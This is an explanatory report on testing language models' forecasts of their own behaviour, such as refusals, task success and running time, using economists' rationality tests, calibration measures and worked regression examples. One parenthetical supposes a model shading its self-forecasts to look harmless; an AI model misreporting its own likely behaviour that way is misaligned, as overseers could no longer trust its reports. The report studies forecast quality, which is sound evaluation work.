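# Testing whether language models predict their own future behaviour rationally

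## Self-forecasts and what would make them rational

A self-forecast is a language model's stated prediction of what it will do or achieve, such as whether it will refuse a request, solve a programming problem, or drop a correct answer when a user pushes back. Developers would like to rely on self-forecasts because they cannot test a model in every situation it will meet. Economists have long tested whether forecasts of inflation and prices are systematically too high or too low, and whether the forecaster ignored information that would have improved them. Both tests also make sense for self-forecasts.

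*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model working inside the coding tool Codex, how many minutes it would take to do each of 222 tasks. The same model did the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median run took 6. 83% of the forecasts were too high, so a few wild guesses do not explain the gap. Whether the forecasts were irrational also depends on what the model could have known and which number it was asked to give.

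Research on self-forecasts grew out of the question of whether a model knows what it knows. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models could often, but not always, tell which factual questions they knew the answer to. Much of the later work asked models for their confidence only after they had answered. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) note that forecasts made in advance have received much less attention. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) widened the subject to what a model knows about its identity, abilities and circumstances, and to whether it can predict its own behaviour. From this literature, Lindsey (2026) concludes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models have "some ability" of both kinds. The early results are now mainly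 of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

### Asking in one conversation, observing in another

A language model continues a given text, called its context, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the model may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. The wording of the request and earlier turns in the conversation also affect how likely the model is to refuse.

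For this reason, whether a model refuses a request is often a matter of propensity, the rate at which it refuses when someone runs the same situation many times. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) base their whole study, *Strangers to Themselves*, on such rates. To measure how readily a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, they asked it 20 exam questions in each of dozens of school and university subjects and counted how often it gave way. For a simulated airline agent that customers press to break company policy, they ran eight episodes per task. They collected the forecasts at temperature 0 but measured the behaviour under repeated random sampling. They consider this mismatch harmless for their purpose, which was to see whether forecasts put situations in the right order. They also grant that it can shift the general level of the forecasts, and a test of bias depends on that level.

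Estimating a propensity requires more than a few runs. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and interprets this as a sign that models rarely waver. But the study collected one response to each of three wordings of a request, so the observed rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The 40–60% range would have been nearly empty even if the models often wavered.

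Gondil collects forecasts with the standard method, the fresh-context protocol. The model first sees a request and is asked to predict whether it will refuse, rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and judge how harmful the request is. Then, in a new conversation that does not include the forecast, the model receives the request alone and responds. A classifier labels the response as a refusal or not, and the researcher compares the label with the forecast. If both steps took place in one conversation, the model would see its forecast when responding and might act to match it.

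The protocol must also prevent the model from doing the task before it forecasts. Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, so a model asked whether it could solve a short programming problem can solve it there first and then report the result. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for their short tasks.

The conversation in which a model makes its forecast also never quite matches the one in which it acts. In the study by Barkan and colleagues, the forecasting prompt included a warning that failing after a confident prediction would be a very costly mistake, but the prompt for the actual attempt did not. Every model overestimated its success rate even though the warning would be expected to lower forecasts, which makes the overestimate more convincing. In a study that found underestimates, the same difference in wording would be a serious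 concern. Gondil adds that deployed models are usually responding partway through a conversation, so their behaviour in an empty context may not match their behaviour in use.

### The economists' definition

The idea of a rational forecast in economics goes back to *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961). Muth proposed that firms, on the whole, expect the prices that the relevant economic theory predicts, given the same information. He argued that information is scarce and that the economic system "generally does not waste it". *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2025) expresses this as an equality between the price people expect and the mathematical expectation of the price, conditional on what they knew one period earlier.

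To apply this to a self-forecast, let $y$ be the outcome, coded as a number: 1 if the model refused or succeeded and 0 if not, or a count of minutes. Let $f$ be the forecast and $I$ the information set, meaning everything the forecaster knew, or could have used, when it made the forecast. The forecast is rational if

$$f = E[y \mid I],$$

that is, if it equals the average outcome over all the cases that look the same on that information. For a yes-or-no outcome this average is a probability. A model that knows it refuses a certain request three times in ten should say 30%. Suppose instead it cannot tell whether a request belongs to a kind it always refuses or a kind it never refuses, and the two are equally common. Then it should say 50%, even though no request in the collection has a propensity anywhere near 50%.

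Muth noted that the hypothesis does not require predictions to be perfect or anyone's actual reasoning to resemble the equations. A model could therefore pass without looking inward, for instance by knowing how AI assistants generally behave, so passing would not show that it has privileged access to itself. Moll objects that economists keep *assuming* rational expectations in settings where no household could form them, such as forecasting an interest rate by way of the whole distribution of wealth in the economy. This objection does not apply to a test, which treats the equation as a hypothesis that evidence could refute.

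The evidence comes from errors. Write $e = y - f$ for the forecast error. Anyone who has all of $I$ also knows $f$, so a rational forecast satisfies

$$E[e \mid I] = E[y \mid I] - f = 0.$$

Now pick any quantity $z$ that belongs to the information set: the length of the request, its topic, the forecast itself. Given $I$, $z$ is a known number, so $E[ze \mid I] = z\,E[e \mid I] = 0$. Averaging over all situations leaves

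$$E[ze] = 0.$$

The errors in a rational forecast can't be predicted from anything the forecaster could have used. Economists call this the orthogonality condition. If a model tended to underestimate its chance of refusing long requests, it could have done better by raising its forecasts for them, so it was not making proper use of length.

The choice of $z$ determines how demanding the condition is. With $z = 1$, it requires only that errors average zero, which economists call unbiasedness. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) tests this condition on a central bank's record. Weak efficiency also requires that past forecasts and past outcomes not predict the error. A forecaster fails it if their past over-optimism predicts that they will be too optimistic again. Zarnowitz (1992) tested a large collection of economic forecasts for bias and for errors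 that persist from one period to the next. Strong efficiency requires that nothing in the information set predict the error. This is the same as the full definition of rationality, and it is far harder to meet. Sargent describes investors in financial markets as searching all sources of information, of which patterns in past prices are only one.

Forecasts can meet the easier condition of being unbiased without meeting the harder one of being efficient. For example, a model's refusal forecasts might run ten points too low on requests about weapons and ten points too high on equally many requests about fraud. The forecasts are unbiased because the errors average zero. They are inefficient because the errors can be predicted from the topic, which was available when the model made its forecasts.

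Two things change when the forecaster is a language model. The good news is that models can be rerun. A quarter's inflation happens once, and an economist never sees the probability behind it. A laboratory can put the same prompt to the same model a hundred times and measure the propensity directly, at least where runs are cheap. (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each task once without a time limit, and even that cost about $10,000 in model access at list prices.)

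The information set is hard to define. In a fresh context, the model has no record of its earlier forecasts or their outcomes. If its errors repeat, an observer with the full record could correct them, but the model could not. It is therefore fair to expect weak efficiency of the model only when the prompt contains the record, as in a further experiment by Barkan and colleagues, which kept each model's earlier successes and failures in context while it judged the next task. Nobody expects a forecaster to work out its propensity exactly from its own weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, although one could argue that a model "has" them and could in principle do so. In practice, the sensible information set is the text in the model's context plus whatever general knowledge it can apply to that text without doing the task. Where to draw this boundary is a judgement, and any finding of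 inefficiency depends on it.

### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and coherence

People use several other words for good forecasts, but none is equivalent to "rational". An invented example shows how most of them differ. A model faces equal numbers of easy tasks, which it solves 70% of the time, and hard tasks, which it solves 30% of the time. Three forecasters predict its success.

| Forecaster | Forecast on easy tasks | Forecast on hard tasks | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Mean squared error |
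|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| States the propensity | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Adds 20 points to the propensity | 90% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success do succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. Calibration is the orthogonality condition from the last section when the information set contains only the forecast itself. The base-rate forecaster therefore gets a perfect score even though its forecasts don't distinguish one task from another.

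Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities where the event occurs than where it does not. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A coin flip gets 0.5. The forecaster who adds 20 points discriminates as well as anyone could here, since adding a constant changes no ranking, and yet it is badly biased. (AUROC stops at 0.70 even for a perfect ranking of the tasks, because luck decides some of the outcomes.)

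The last column measures accuracy by squared error, which is called the Brier score when outcomes are yes or no. The inflated forecaster does no better than the base-rate forecaster, which cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones, because its bias adds exactly as much error as its knowledge of difficulty removes. The forecaster who states the propensity still scores 0.21. This error is due to chance, and no rational forecaster with the same information could do better, so an inaccurate forecast can still be rational. The base-rate forecaster is rational if nothing in the task description reveals the difficulty, since 50% is then the right answer, but otherwise it is ignoring useful information.

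Real models come close to the two flawed rows. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on household chores in a text simulation. At temperature 0, before any training in forecasting, the model gave its chance of success as exactly 0.50 before every task in a 64-task trial. A constant forecast cannot distinguish tasks the model will complete from those it will fail. This one was also well above the base rate, since the untrained model completed only about a fifth of its episodes in the main runs. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B showed the opposite pattern in Gondil's refusal data. It was about as good as the best models at separating the requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal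 far too often. Its ECE was 0.216, against 0.017 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These two figures are comparable with each other but probably not with ECEs from other studies, because Gondil does not explain how confidence ratings from 1 to 5 were converted into probabilities.

Forecasts can also be tested for coherence, which means that they obey the laws of probability among themselves. A model that gives a 70% chance of refusing a request and a 40% chance of not refusing it is incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) checked models' forecasts of stock returns for coherence. In one of the worse cases, a model put the chance of a return in one range at 0.4000, in the adjoining range at 0.3833, and in the two ranges together at 0.8167, although the first two figures sum to 0.7833. Someone who could bet at those odds would profit whatever the market did by buying a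 bet on each range and selling a bet on the two combined.

Rational forecasts made from one information set are always coherent, because conditional expectations obey the laws of probability, but coherent forecasts need not be rational. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent. Likewise, a model that gives 0% for refusing and 100% for complying, and then refuses, has broken no law of probability. Coherence is still some evidence of quality, since it correlated with accuracy across the fifteen models Andrews and Sarkar tested (a rank correlation of 0.91). But making forecasts coherent does not necessarily make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of repairing inconsistent forecasts of world events, and one method that removed every measured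 inconsistency made the squared error 4% worse. Coherence checks are attractive because they need no outcomes, but outcomes are usually available for self-forecasts, and a test that uses them has more evidence.

### Which number the score rewards

The definition of rationality above assumes that the forecaster is trying to state an average. That is the right thing to state if the penalty is squared error. For any forecast $f$,

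$$E[(y-f)^2 \mid I] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid I) + (E[y \mid I] - f)^2.$$

The variance term comes from chance, and the forecaster cannot change it. The other term is zero when $f$ equals the expected outcome and grows as $f$ moves away from it in either direction. The best forecast is different under other penalties. If the penalty is the absolute size of the miss, the best forecast is the median, which the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below.

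A yes-or-no answer scored as right or wrong rewards naming the likelier option, and here the difference can mislead badly. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 requests with propensity 0.3 and knows it. Its best answer to "will you refuse?" is no, every time, and it will be right about 70 times. If it tried to be representative and said yes to a random 30 of the requests, it would expect to be right only 58 times. But code those hundred answers as forecasts of 0, set them beside a refusal rate of 30%, and the model seems to understate its refusals by 30 points. It has made no mistake. The researcher has applied a test for averages to answers that were never averages. (A forecaster with other aims, such as looking harmless, raises a different problem.)

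Forecasts of running time have the same problem. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked "How long will it take you", which doesn't specify a mean or a median, and they measured the gap between forecast and actual time as a ratio. Durations usually have a long tail of slow runs, so the mean is higher than the typical time, and a model that honestly reports means will look pessimistic by that measure. This might explain the overestimates by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose forecasts were typically 1.3 and 1.4 times the actual time. If the times for repeated runs of one task follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a typical spread of about a factor of two either way would produce a gap of that size. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time, which would require a spread of more than a factor of four, and that seems a lot for one model repeating one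 task. Nobody can be certain without repeated runs, but Sol's forecasts look too high whether they are read as means or medians.

### Regression, standard errors and rejection

Averages over a finite number of tasks are rarely exactly zero, even for a perfect forecaster, so the test is whether the gap from zero is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose a model gives itself a 60% chance of success on average and then succeeds on 54% of 400 tasks. Its average error is minus 6 percentage points. The standard error measures how far this average would typically fall from its true value if the test were repeated with new tasks. For yes-or-no outcomes, the individual errors have a spread of about 0.5, and dividing that by the square root of the number of tasks gives a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$. The 6-point gap is therefore 2.4 standard errors. If the forecasts were unbiased,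 a gap at least this large would occur in fewer than 2% of repetitions. This percentage is the p-value, and by convention researchers reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are unbiased when it is below 5%, which corresponds to a gap of roughly two standard errors. With 100 tasks, the standard error would be 0.05, so the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors and the test would not reject the hypothesis.

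Regression extends this from an average to a relationship between two quantities. It plots one against the other, with a dot for each task, and fits the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the dots. The line has an intercept (its height where the horizontal quantity is zero) and a slope (how much the vertical quantity changes, on average, per unit of the horizontal one). A test of efficiency puts the forecast error on the vertical axis and some piece of available information on the horizontal. If the forecasts are rational, the true intercept and slope are both zero, so we reject rationality if the fitted values are too far from zero relative to their standard errors.

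*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) runs such a regression on language models that trade in a simulated market, regressing each agent's price-forecast error on its previous error. An agent passes if its slope does not differ significantly from zero. By this test GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest type of model in the comparison, came out as the most rational. That ranking deserves suspicion because a slope can be nonzero even when the test fails to detect it. An agent may pass because its errors really are unpredictable, or because its forecasts are so erratic that the slope is estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero.

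Tests can also reject rationality too readily. Testing twenty pieces of information at the 5% level should produce about one false rejection even for a perfectly efficient forecaster, and strong efficiency sets no limit on how many pieces could be tested. The simple formula for the standard error also assumes that the tasks are independent. Gondil's 900 observations per model come from 300 requests in three wordings each, and if results are similar across wordings, the data hold less information than 900 separate requests would. With a very large sample, even a trivial bias can lead to rejection. For example, with 100,000 runs, a bias of half a percentage point is more than three standard errors from zero, which is a firm rejection of rationality over an error that would hardly matter to anyone using the forecast.

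## The regression test for bias

A forecaster always knows its own forecast, so the forecast belongs to every information set. If a model's high forecasts usually turn out too high, it would have done better to lower them. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) used this idea to build what became the standard test of forecast bias. They fitted a straight line to a plot of outcomes against forecasts and compared it with the 45-degree line, on which every outcome equals its forecast.

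### Why the line should have intercept 0 and slope 1

The 45-degree line follows from the definition of a rational forecast, $f = E[y \mid I]$. Take all the tasks that receive the same forecast, however much they differ otherwise, and average their outcomes. Since $f$ is part of $I$,

$$E[y \mid f] = E\big[E[y \mid I] \mid f\big] = E[f \mid f] = f.$$

Rational forecasts are therefore calibrated. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression is

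$$y = \alpha + \beta f + u,$$

where $u$ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. Least squares sets $\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$ and $\alpha = E[y] - \beta E[f]$. Substituting $y = f + e$, with $e$ the forecast error as before, gives

$$\beta = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad \alpha = E[e] + (1-\beta)\,E[f].$$

The errors of a rational forecast average zero and are uncorrelated with the forecast, so $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. The slope $\beta$ can be estimated only if the forecasts vary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stated 50% before every task in the household simulation, so $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ was zero and $\beta$ could not be estimated.

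The outcome has to go on the vertical axis. Mincer and Zarnowitz put it there because forecasts are made before outcomes are known, but swapping the axes would also make good forecasters look bad. The forecaster from the last section correctly stated 70% for easy tasks and 30% for hard ones, and nobody with the same information could have done better. Yet regressing its forecasts on the outcomes would give a slope of only 0.16, because its average forecast was 58% for the tasks that succeeded and 42% for those that failed.

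A slope below 1 means that when forecasts rise, outcomes rise by less on average. The forecasts are more spread out than the forecaster's knowledge justifies. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of one kind of task and 30% of another, but forecasts 90% and 10%. Its forecasts are 80 points apart and its success rates are only 40 points apart, so the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 0.25. Random noise in the forecasts also lowers the slope, which a later section discusses.

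A slope above 1 means the forecasts are not extreme enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example, though its models stated their confidence in answers and did not forecast in advance. Across four levels of question difficulty, average confidence rose by 46 points from the hardest to the easiest, while accuracy rose by at least 58.

Testing the mean error alone would miss the errors of the model that forecasts 90% and 10%, because they cancel out. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore test $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ together. They call a forecast with a slope of 1 "efficient". Their use of the word is narrower than this report's because it covers only errors that can be predicted from the forecast itself.

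### A worked example

Suppose a model forecasts its success on 100 tasks and then attempts them.

| Forecast | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

The fitted line is $y = 0.15 + 0.5f$, which happens to pass exactly through all three success rates. The mean forecast is 0.76, and the model succeeds on 0.53 of the tasks.

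| Quantity | Estimate | Value if rational | Standard error | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | −0.23 | 0 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| Intercept | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Slope | 0.50 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.6 |

Judged separately, neither the intercept nor the slope is significantly different from its rational value. The joint test still rejects overwhelmingly. It compares the squared errors around the 45-degree line, which sum to 30.2, with those around the fitted line, which sum to 24.3:

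$$F = \frac{(30.2 - 24.3)/2}{24.3/98} = 11.9.$$

The 2 is the number of restrictions being tested, and the 98 is the number of tasks minus the two fitted coefficients. By the usual formula, a rational forecaster would produce an $F$ at least this large about once in 40,000 repetitions.

The separate tests miss this because errors in the intercept and slope estimates are correlated. The fitted line must pass through the point defined by the mean forecast and mean outcome, and the data fix the height of that point to within about 0.05. With a slope of 1, a line through that point has an intercept of −0.23, and with an intercept of 0, it has a slope of 0.70. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are each plausible alone, but the line with both is far from the data. A study that finds an intercept not significantly different from 0 and a slope not significantly different from 1 has therefore not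 shown that its forecasts are unbiased.

### How much of the error recalibration removes

The model's Brier score is 0.302. Let $w_k$ be the share of tasks at forecast level $f_k$, $\bar y_k$ the success rate at that level, and $\bar y$ the overall success rate. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}},$$

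which in the example is $0.302 = 0.249 - 0.006 + 0.059$.

The uncertainty term is the score of someone who states 53% before every task. Resolution is the credit for sorting the tasks into groups with different success rates, and it is tiny here because the rates run only from 40% to 60%. Miscalibration is the penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the groups' actual success rates. The penalty is about ten times the credit, so an overseer would have done better to ignore the model's predictions and use its average success rate.

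Recalibration keeps the groups and replaces the numbers. Mincer and Zarnowitz use the fitted line itself as the correction:

$$f^{*} = \hat\alpha + \hat\beta f.$$

In the example this turns 0.9 into 0.6, 0.7 into 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.4, and the Brier score falls to 0.243. Their version of the decomposition divides the correction into two steps:

$$E[(y-f)^2] = (\bar y - \bar f)^2 + (1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f) + (1-r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

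where $r^2$ is the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts explain. Subtracting 0.23 from every forecast removes the first term, 0.053. That leaves a score of 0.249, no better than always stating 53%. Halving each forecast's distance from the mean then removes the second term, 0.006. The remaining 0.243 is out of reach of any such formula, because recalibration cannot separate two tasks to which the model gave the same forecast.

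Recalibration does not normally change the ranking of tasks either. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted a similar two-number correction to stated confidence in 22 combinations of model and task. The slope was positive every time, so the order of the forecasts stayed the same.

The correction works slightly less well on new tasks because the line is an estimate. Fitting its slope and intercept to 100 tasks adds about 0.005 to the expected squared error. That is small compared with the 0.059 the correction removes, but nearly as large as the model's entire resolution.

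### Outcomes that are only 0 or 1

The ordinary formula for the slope's standard error assumes that outcomes scatter equally around the line at every forecast level. Yes-or-no outcomes do not. Their variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance. Robust standard errors avoid the assumption by using each task's own squared residual:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta)^2 = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2\,\hat u_i^2}{\big[\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2\big]^2}.$$

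In the worked example the two formulas agree to within 0.01, because all three success rates are close to 50%. They can differ a good deal for a model that succeeds nearly always on some tasks and nearly never on others. (Repeated runs of one task need a further adjustment, which comes later with the other reasons for false rejections.)

A straight line has another awkward feature. As the lecture notes *Logistic Regression* point out, it can predict probabilities above 1. The statistician David Cox proposed an alternative in 1958, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* describes it as the most prominent method of recalibration in medicine. It fits the line to log-odds instead of probabilities:

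$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{f}{1-f},$$

where $p$ is the probability of success given the forecast. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, then $p = f$, so the joint hypothesis is the same as before. Machine-learning researchers use the same equation to correct a model's stated confidence and call it Platt scaling.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, interpret the logistic slope much as Mincer and Zarnowitz interpret theirs. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. Medical statisticians often take the intercept from a second fit with the slope held at 1, so that it measures general over- or underestimation. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) define it this way in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*. In the worked example, the ordinary fit gives an intercept of −0.35 and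 the second fit gives −1.23. Both are correct, but only the second measures the model's general overestimation.

The logistic slope in the example is 0.35, with a standard error of 0.23. This is 2.8 standard errors below 1, so the test clearly rejects a slope of 1, although the straight-line slope was not significantly below 1 on the same data. The two tests have different hypotheses. A straight-line slope of 1 would mean that the model was too optimistic by a constant number of percentage points, giving success rates of 67%, 47% and 27%. A logistic slope of 1 would mean that it was too optimistic by a constant amount of log-odds, giving about 73%, 41% and 23%. The observed rates of 60%, 50% and 40% are further from the second set. A slope is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states the scale, whereas the joint test has the same hypothesis on both scales.

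Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, which causes problems in practice because language models sometimes give such forecasts. Llama-3.3-70B gave 0% for every subject in Blandfort and Pawar's pushback experiment. A researcher can replace 0% with 1% or 0.1%, but the fitted slope may depend heavily on the choice. For models that often answer 0% or 100%, the straight line with robust standard errors is probably the better default. Bare yes-or-no forecasts contain only zeros and ones, and the section on refusals treats them separately.

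Forecasts can also pass either version and still be miscalibrated, as Van Calster and colleagues warn. Suppose a model forecasts 10%, 50% and 90% equally often and succeeds on 20%, 30% and 100% of those tasks. The straight line has intercept 0 and slope 1, although the forecasts are off by 10, 20 and 10 percentage points. A plot of success rates by forecast level shows these errors if there are enough tasks at each level.

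### How many tasks the test needs

With 100 tasks, the straight-line slope in the worked example has a standard error of 0.32. The estimate of 0.5 is 1.6 standard errors from both 0 and 1, so these data are not enough to tell whether the model judges difficulty correctly (a slope of 1) or its forecasts contain no information about difficulty (a slope of 0).

Statisticians call the chance that a test detects a real departure its power. If the true slope is 0.5, a test of the slope on 100 such tasks has a power of about 35%. For 80%, a common target, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to leave a margin for bad luck. A gap of 0.5 then requires a standard error of 0.18. Since

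$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.243}{0.0244\,n}},$$

the test needs about 310 tasks. The mean error is much easier to detect. A gap of 23 points would show up with 80% power in about 40 tasks.

The spread of the forecasts matters as much as the number of tasks. Halving their standard deviation would roughly quadruple the number of tasks the test needs. If a model gives nearly every task a forecast between 80% and 95%, a study may include hundreds of tasks and still be unable to estimate the slope.

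Medical researchers face the same problem when they check risk scores on new patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 checks of a covid-19 risk score, each on 100 patients, and drew the outcomes so that the score was exactly right. Among patients with a forecast of 0.9, the estimated rate of deterioration still ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the checks. In simulations from *External validation of clinical prediction models*, the 95% confidence interval for the logistic slope was 0.33 wide on average even with 922 patients, about 200 of whom had the condition.

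Running a language model several times on each task can reduce the number of tasks needed. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and used the fraction correct as the outcome. How much this helps depends on whether results vary between runs of the same task or only between tasks. If all tasks with the same forecast had the same chance of success, such as 60% for those with a forecast of 0.9, ten runs per task would cut the slope's standard error in the example from 0.32 to 0.10. If the model always solved some of those tasks and never solved the others, only adding more tasks would reduce the error.

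### Forecasts of the outside world

Economists often fail these tests. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined nine series of annual forecasts of American output, consumption, investment and industrial production between 1953 and 1963, made by business economists and financial experts. Most of the series failed the joint test, largely because the forecasters had underestimated output and consumption. All nine slopes were below 1, eight of them between 0.91 and 0.97. Ten or eleven years of data were enough to estimate most slopes closely because the economy was growing steadily, and in eight of the nine series the forecasts explained more than 90% of the variance in outcomes. The forecasts in the worked example explain 2%, which is closer to what a researcher should expect with yes-or-no outcomes.

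A failed test does not prove that the economists were irrational. Hajdini and Kurmann (2022), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, show that the errors in professional forecasts are predictable in different ways in different decades. They argue that rational forecasters could produce this pattern if economic policy sometimes changes course. A forecaster who rightly allows for a change that does not happen will look biased over those years. This explanation applies less well to a fixed version of a model facing a fixed set of tasks.

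Language models differ widely in how often their economic forecasts fail the regression test for bias. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran the full regression on 15 models, each placed in a simulated market with five copies of itself. The agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and the dividend and interest rate implied a value of 60. The test rejected the hypothesis of unbiased forecasts for 100% of GPT-4o Mini agents, 81% of GPT-4.1 agents, 25% of GPT-5 Mini agents and none of the Gemini-3-Flash agents, compared with 69% of the human participants in the original experiment.

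Gemini-3-Flash achieved that perfect record without ever having to predict a price that moved. The market price depended on the agents' own forecasts, and all six agents forecast 60 in every period, which kept the price at exactly 60. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five agents running Qwen3-14B, a model prone to price bubbles, it earned an average of 536 points per period out of the 1,300 available for a perfect forecast. The test can also miss bubbles, because agents who correctly forecast a bubble make no forecast error. Markets of OpenAI's o3 agents formed a bubble in every run, yet the test found bias in only 22% of the agents. A model's forecast of its own behaviour might also help cause that behaviour, as a later section discusses.

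Results from older models show clearly that a small mean error can hide a bad slope. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) regressed price-forecast errors on the forecasts themselves, which is equivalent to testing for a slope of 1. GPT-4o had the smallest mean error of the six models for the current period's price, but most of its agents failed the regression test. Most GPT-3.5 agents failed it too, although GPT-3.5 had looked the most rational when the test was whether one error predicted the next. GPT-3.5's mean errors were also significantly different from zero at every horizon, which supports the suspicion that it had passed the earlier test for the wrong reason.

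In Bini, Cong and colleagues' *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), models saw 40 values of a random series they could not influence and predicted the next ones. Smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, treated the series as more persistent than it was, while larger models of the same period came close to its true persistence. Overstating persistence lowers the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope. If half of each deviation from the average carries over to the next period but a model expects 80% to, its forecasts vary too much and the slope is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

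Tests on past events have another flaw, because a model may have read about the outcome in its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculate in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that if this knowledge moves a forecast only halfway to the true outcome, the forecast gets 75% of the improvement in squared error that full knowledge would bring. Self-forecasts mostly avoid this problem, since nobody can have written about a run that has not happened yet.

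No published study appears to have run the full regression on a model's forecasts of itself, so its results must be read off published figures. *Blind Spots* (2026) comes fairly close. Its researchers asked each model five times for its chance of success before every task, averaged the answers, and reported the Brier score and the mean error. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* fitted Platt scaling to models' own success rates, but used the two fitted numbers to correct forecasts and not to test them. Where a study reports success rates by forecast level, the line is easy to fit, as in the worked example. Otherwise the slope can be recovered from four summary figures, namely the Brier score $B$, the mean forecast, the success rate and the variance of the forecasts:

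$$\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{\bar y(1-\bar y) + (\bar y - \bar f)^2 - B}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\right].$$

For the worked example, this gives 0.5 again. If a study does not report the variance of the forecasts, a reader can check the mean error but not the slope.

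## Forecasts of task success, cost and duration

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments in 2025 on how well models forecast their own success at programming. They tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, every model overestimated its success in every experiment. The experiments differed in how the researchers chose the tasks and in what the models had already seen, and both affect how strongly the overestimates count against the models.

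### Success on single tasks

The simplest experiment used BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model read a task, gave its chance of solving it as a percentage, and attempted it in a separate conversation. With that many tasks, the standard error of the mean error is only about 1.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gap large enough to matter in practice. All the models were biased, as measured by their mean error.

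Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, while the Llama and GPT families showed no trend. The Claude trend is partly a product of the method, because the capability score that Barkan and colleagues used to order the models includes BigCodeBench itself. A model that solves more tasks while giving the same forecasts will appear less overconfident even if its self-knowledge has not improved. AUROC is more informative here. It was above 0.5 for most models and tended to rise with capability among the Claude models, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

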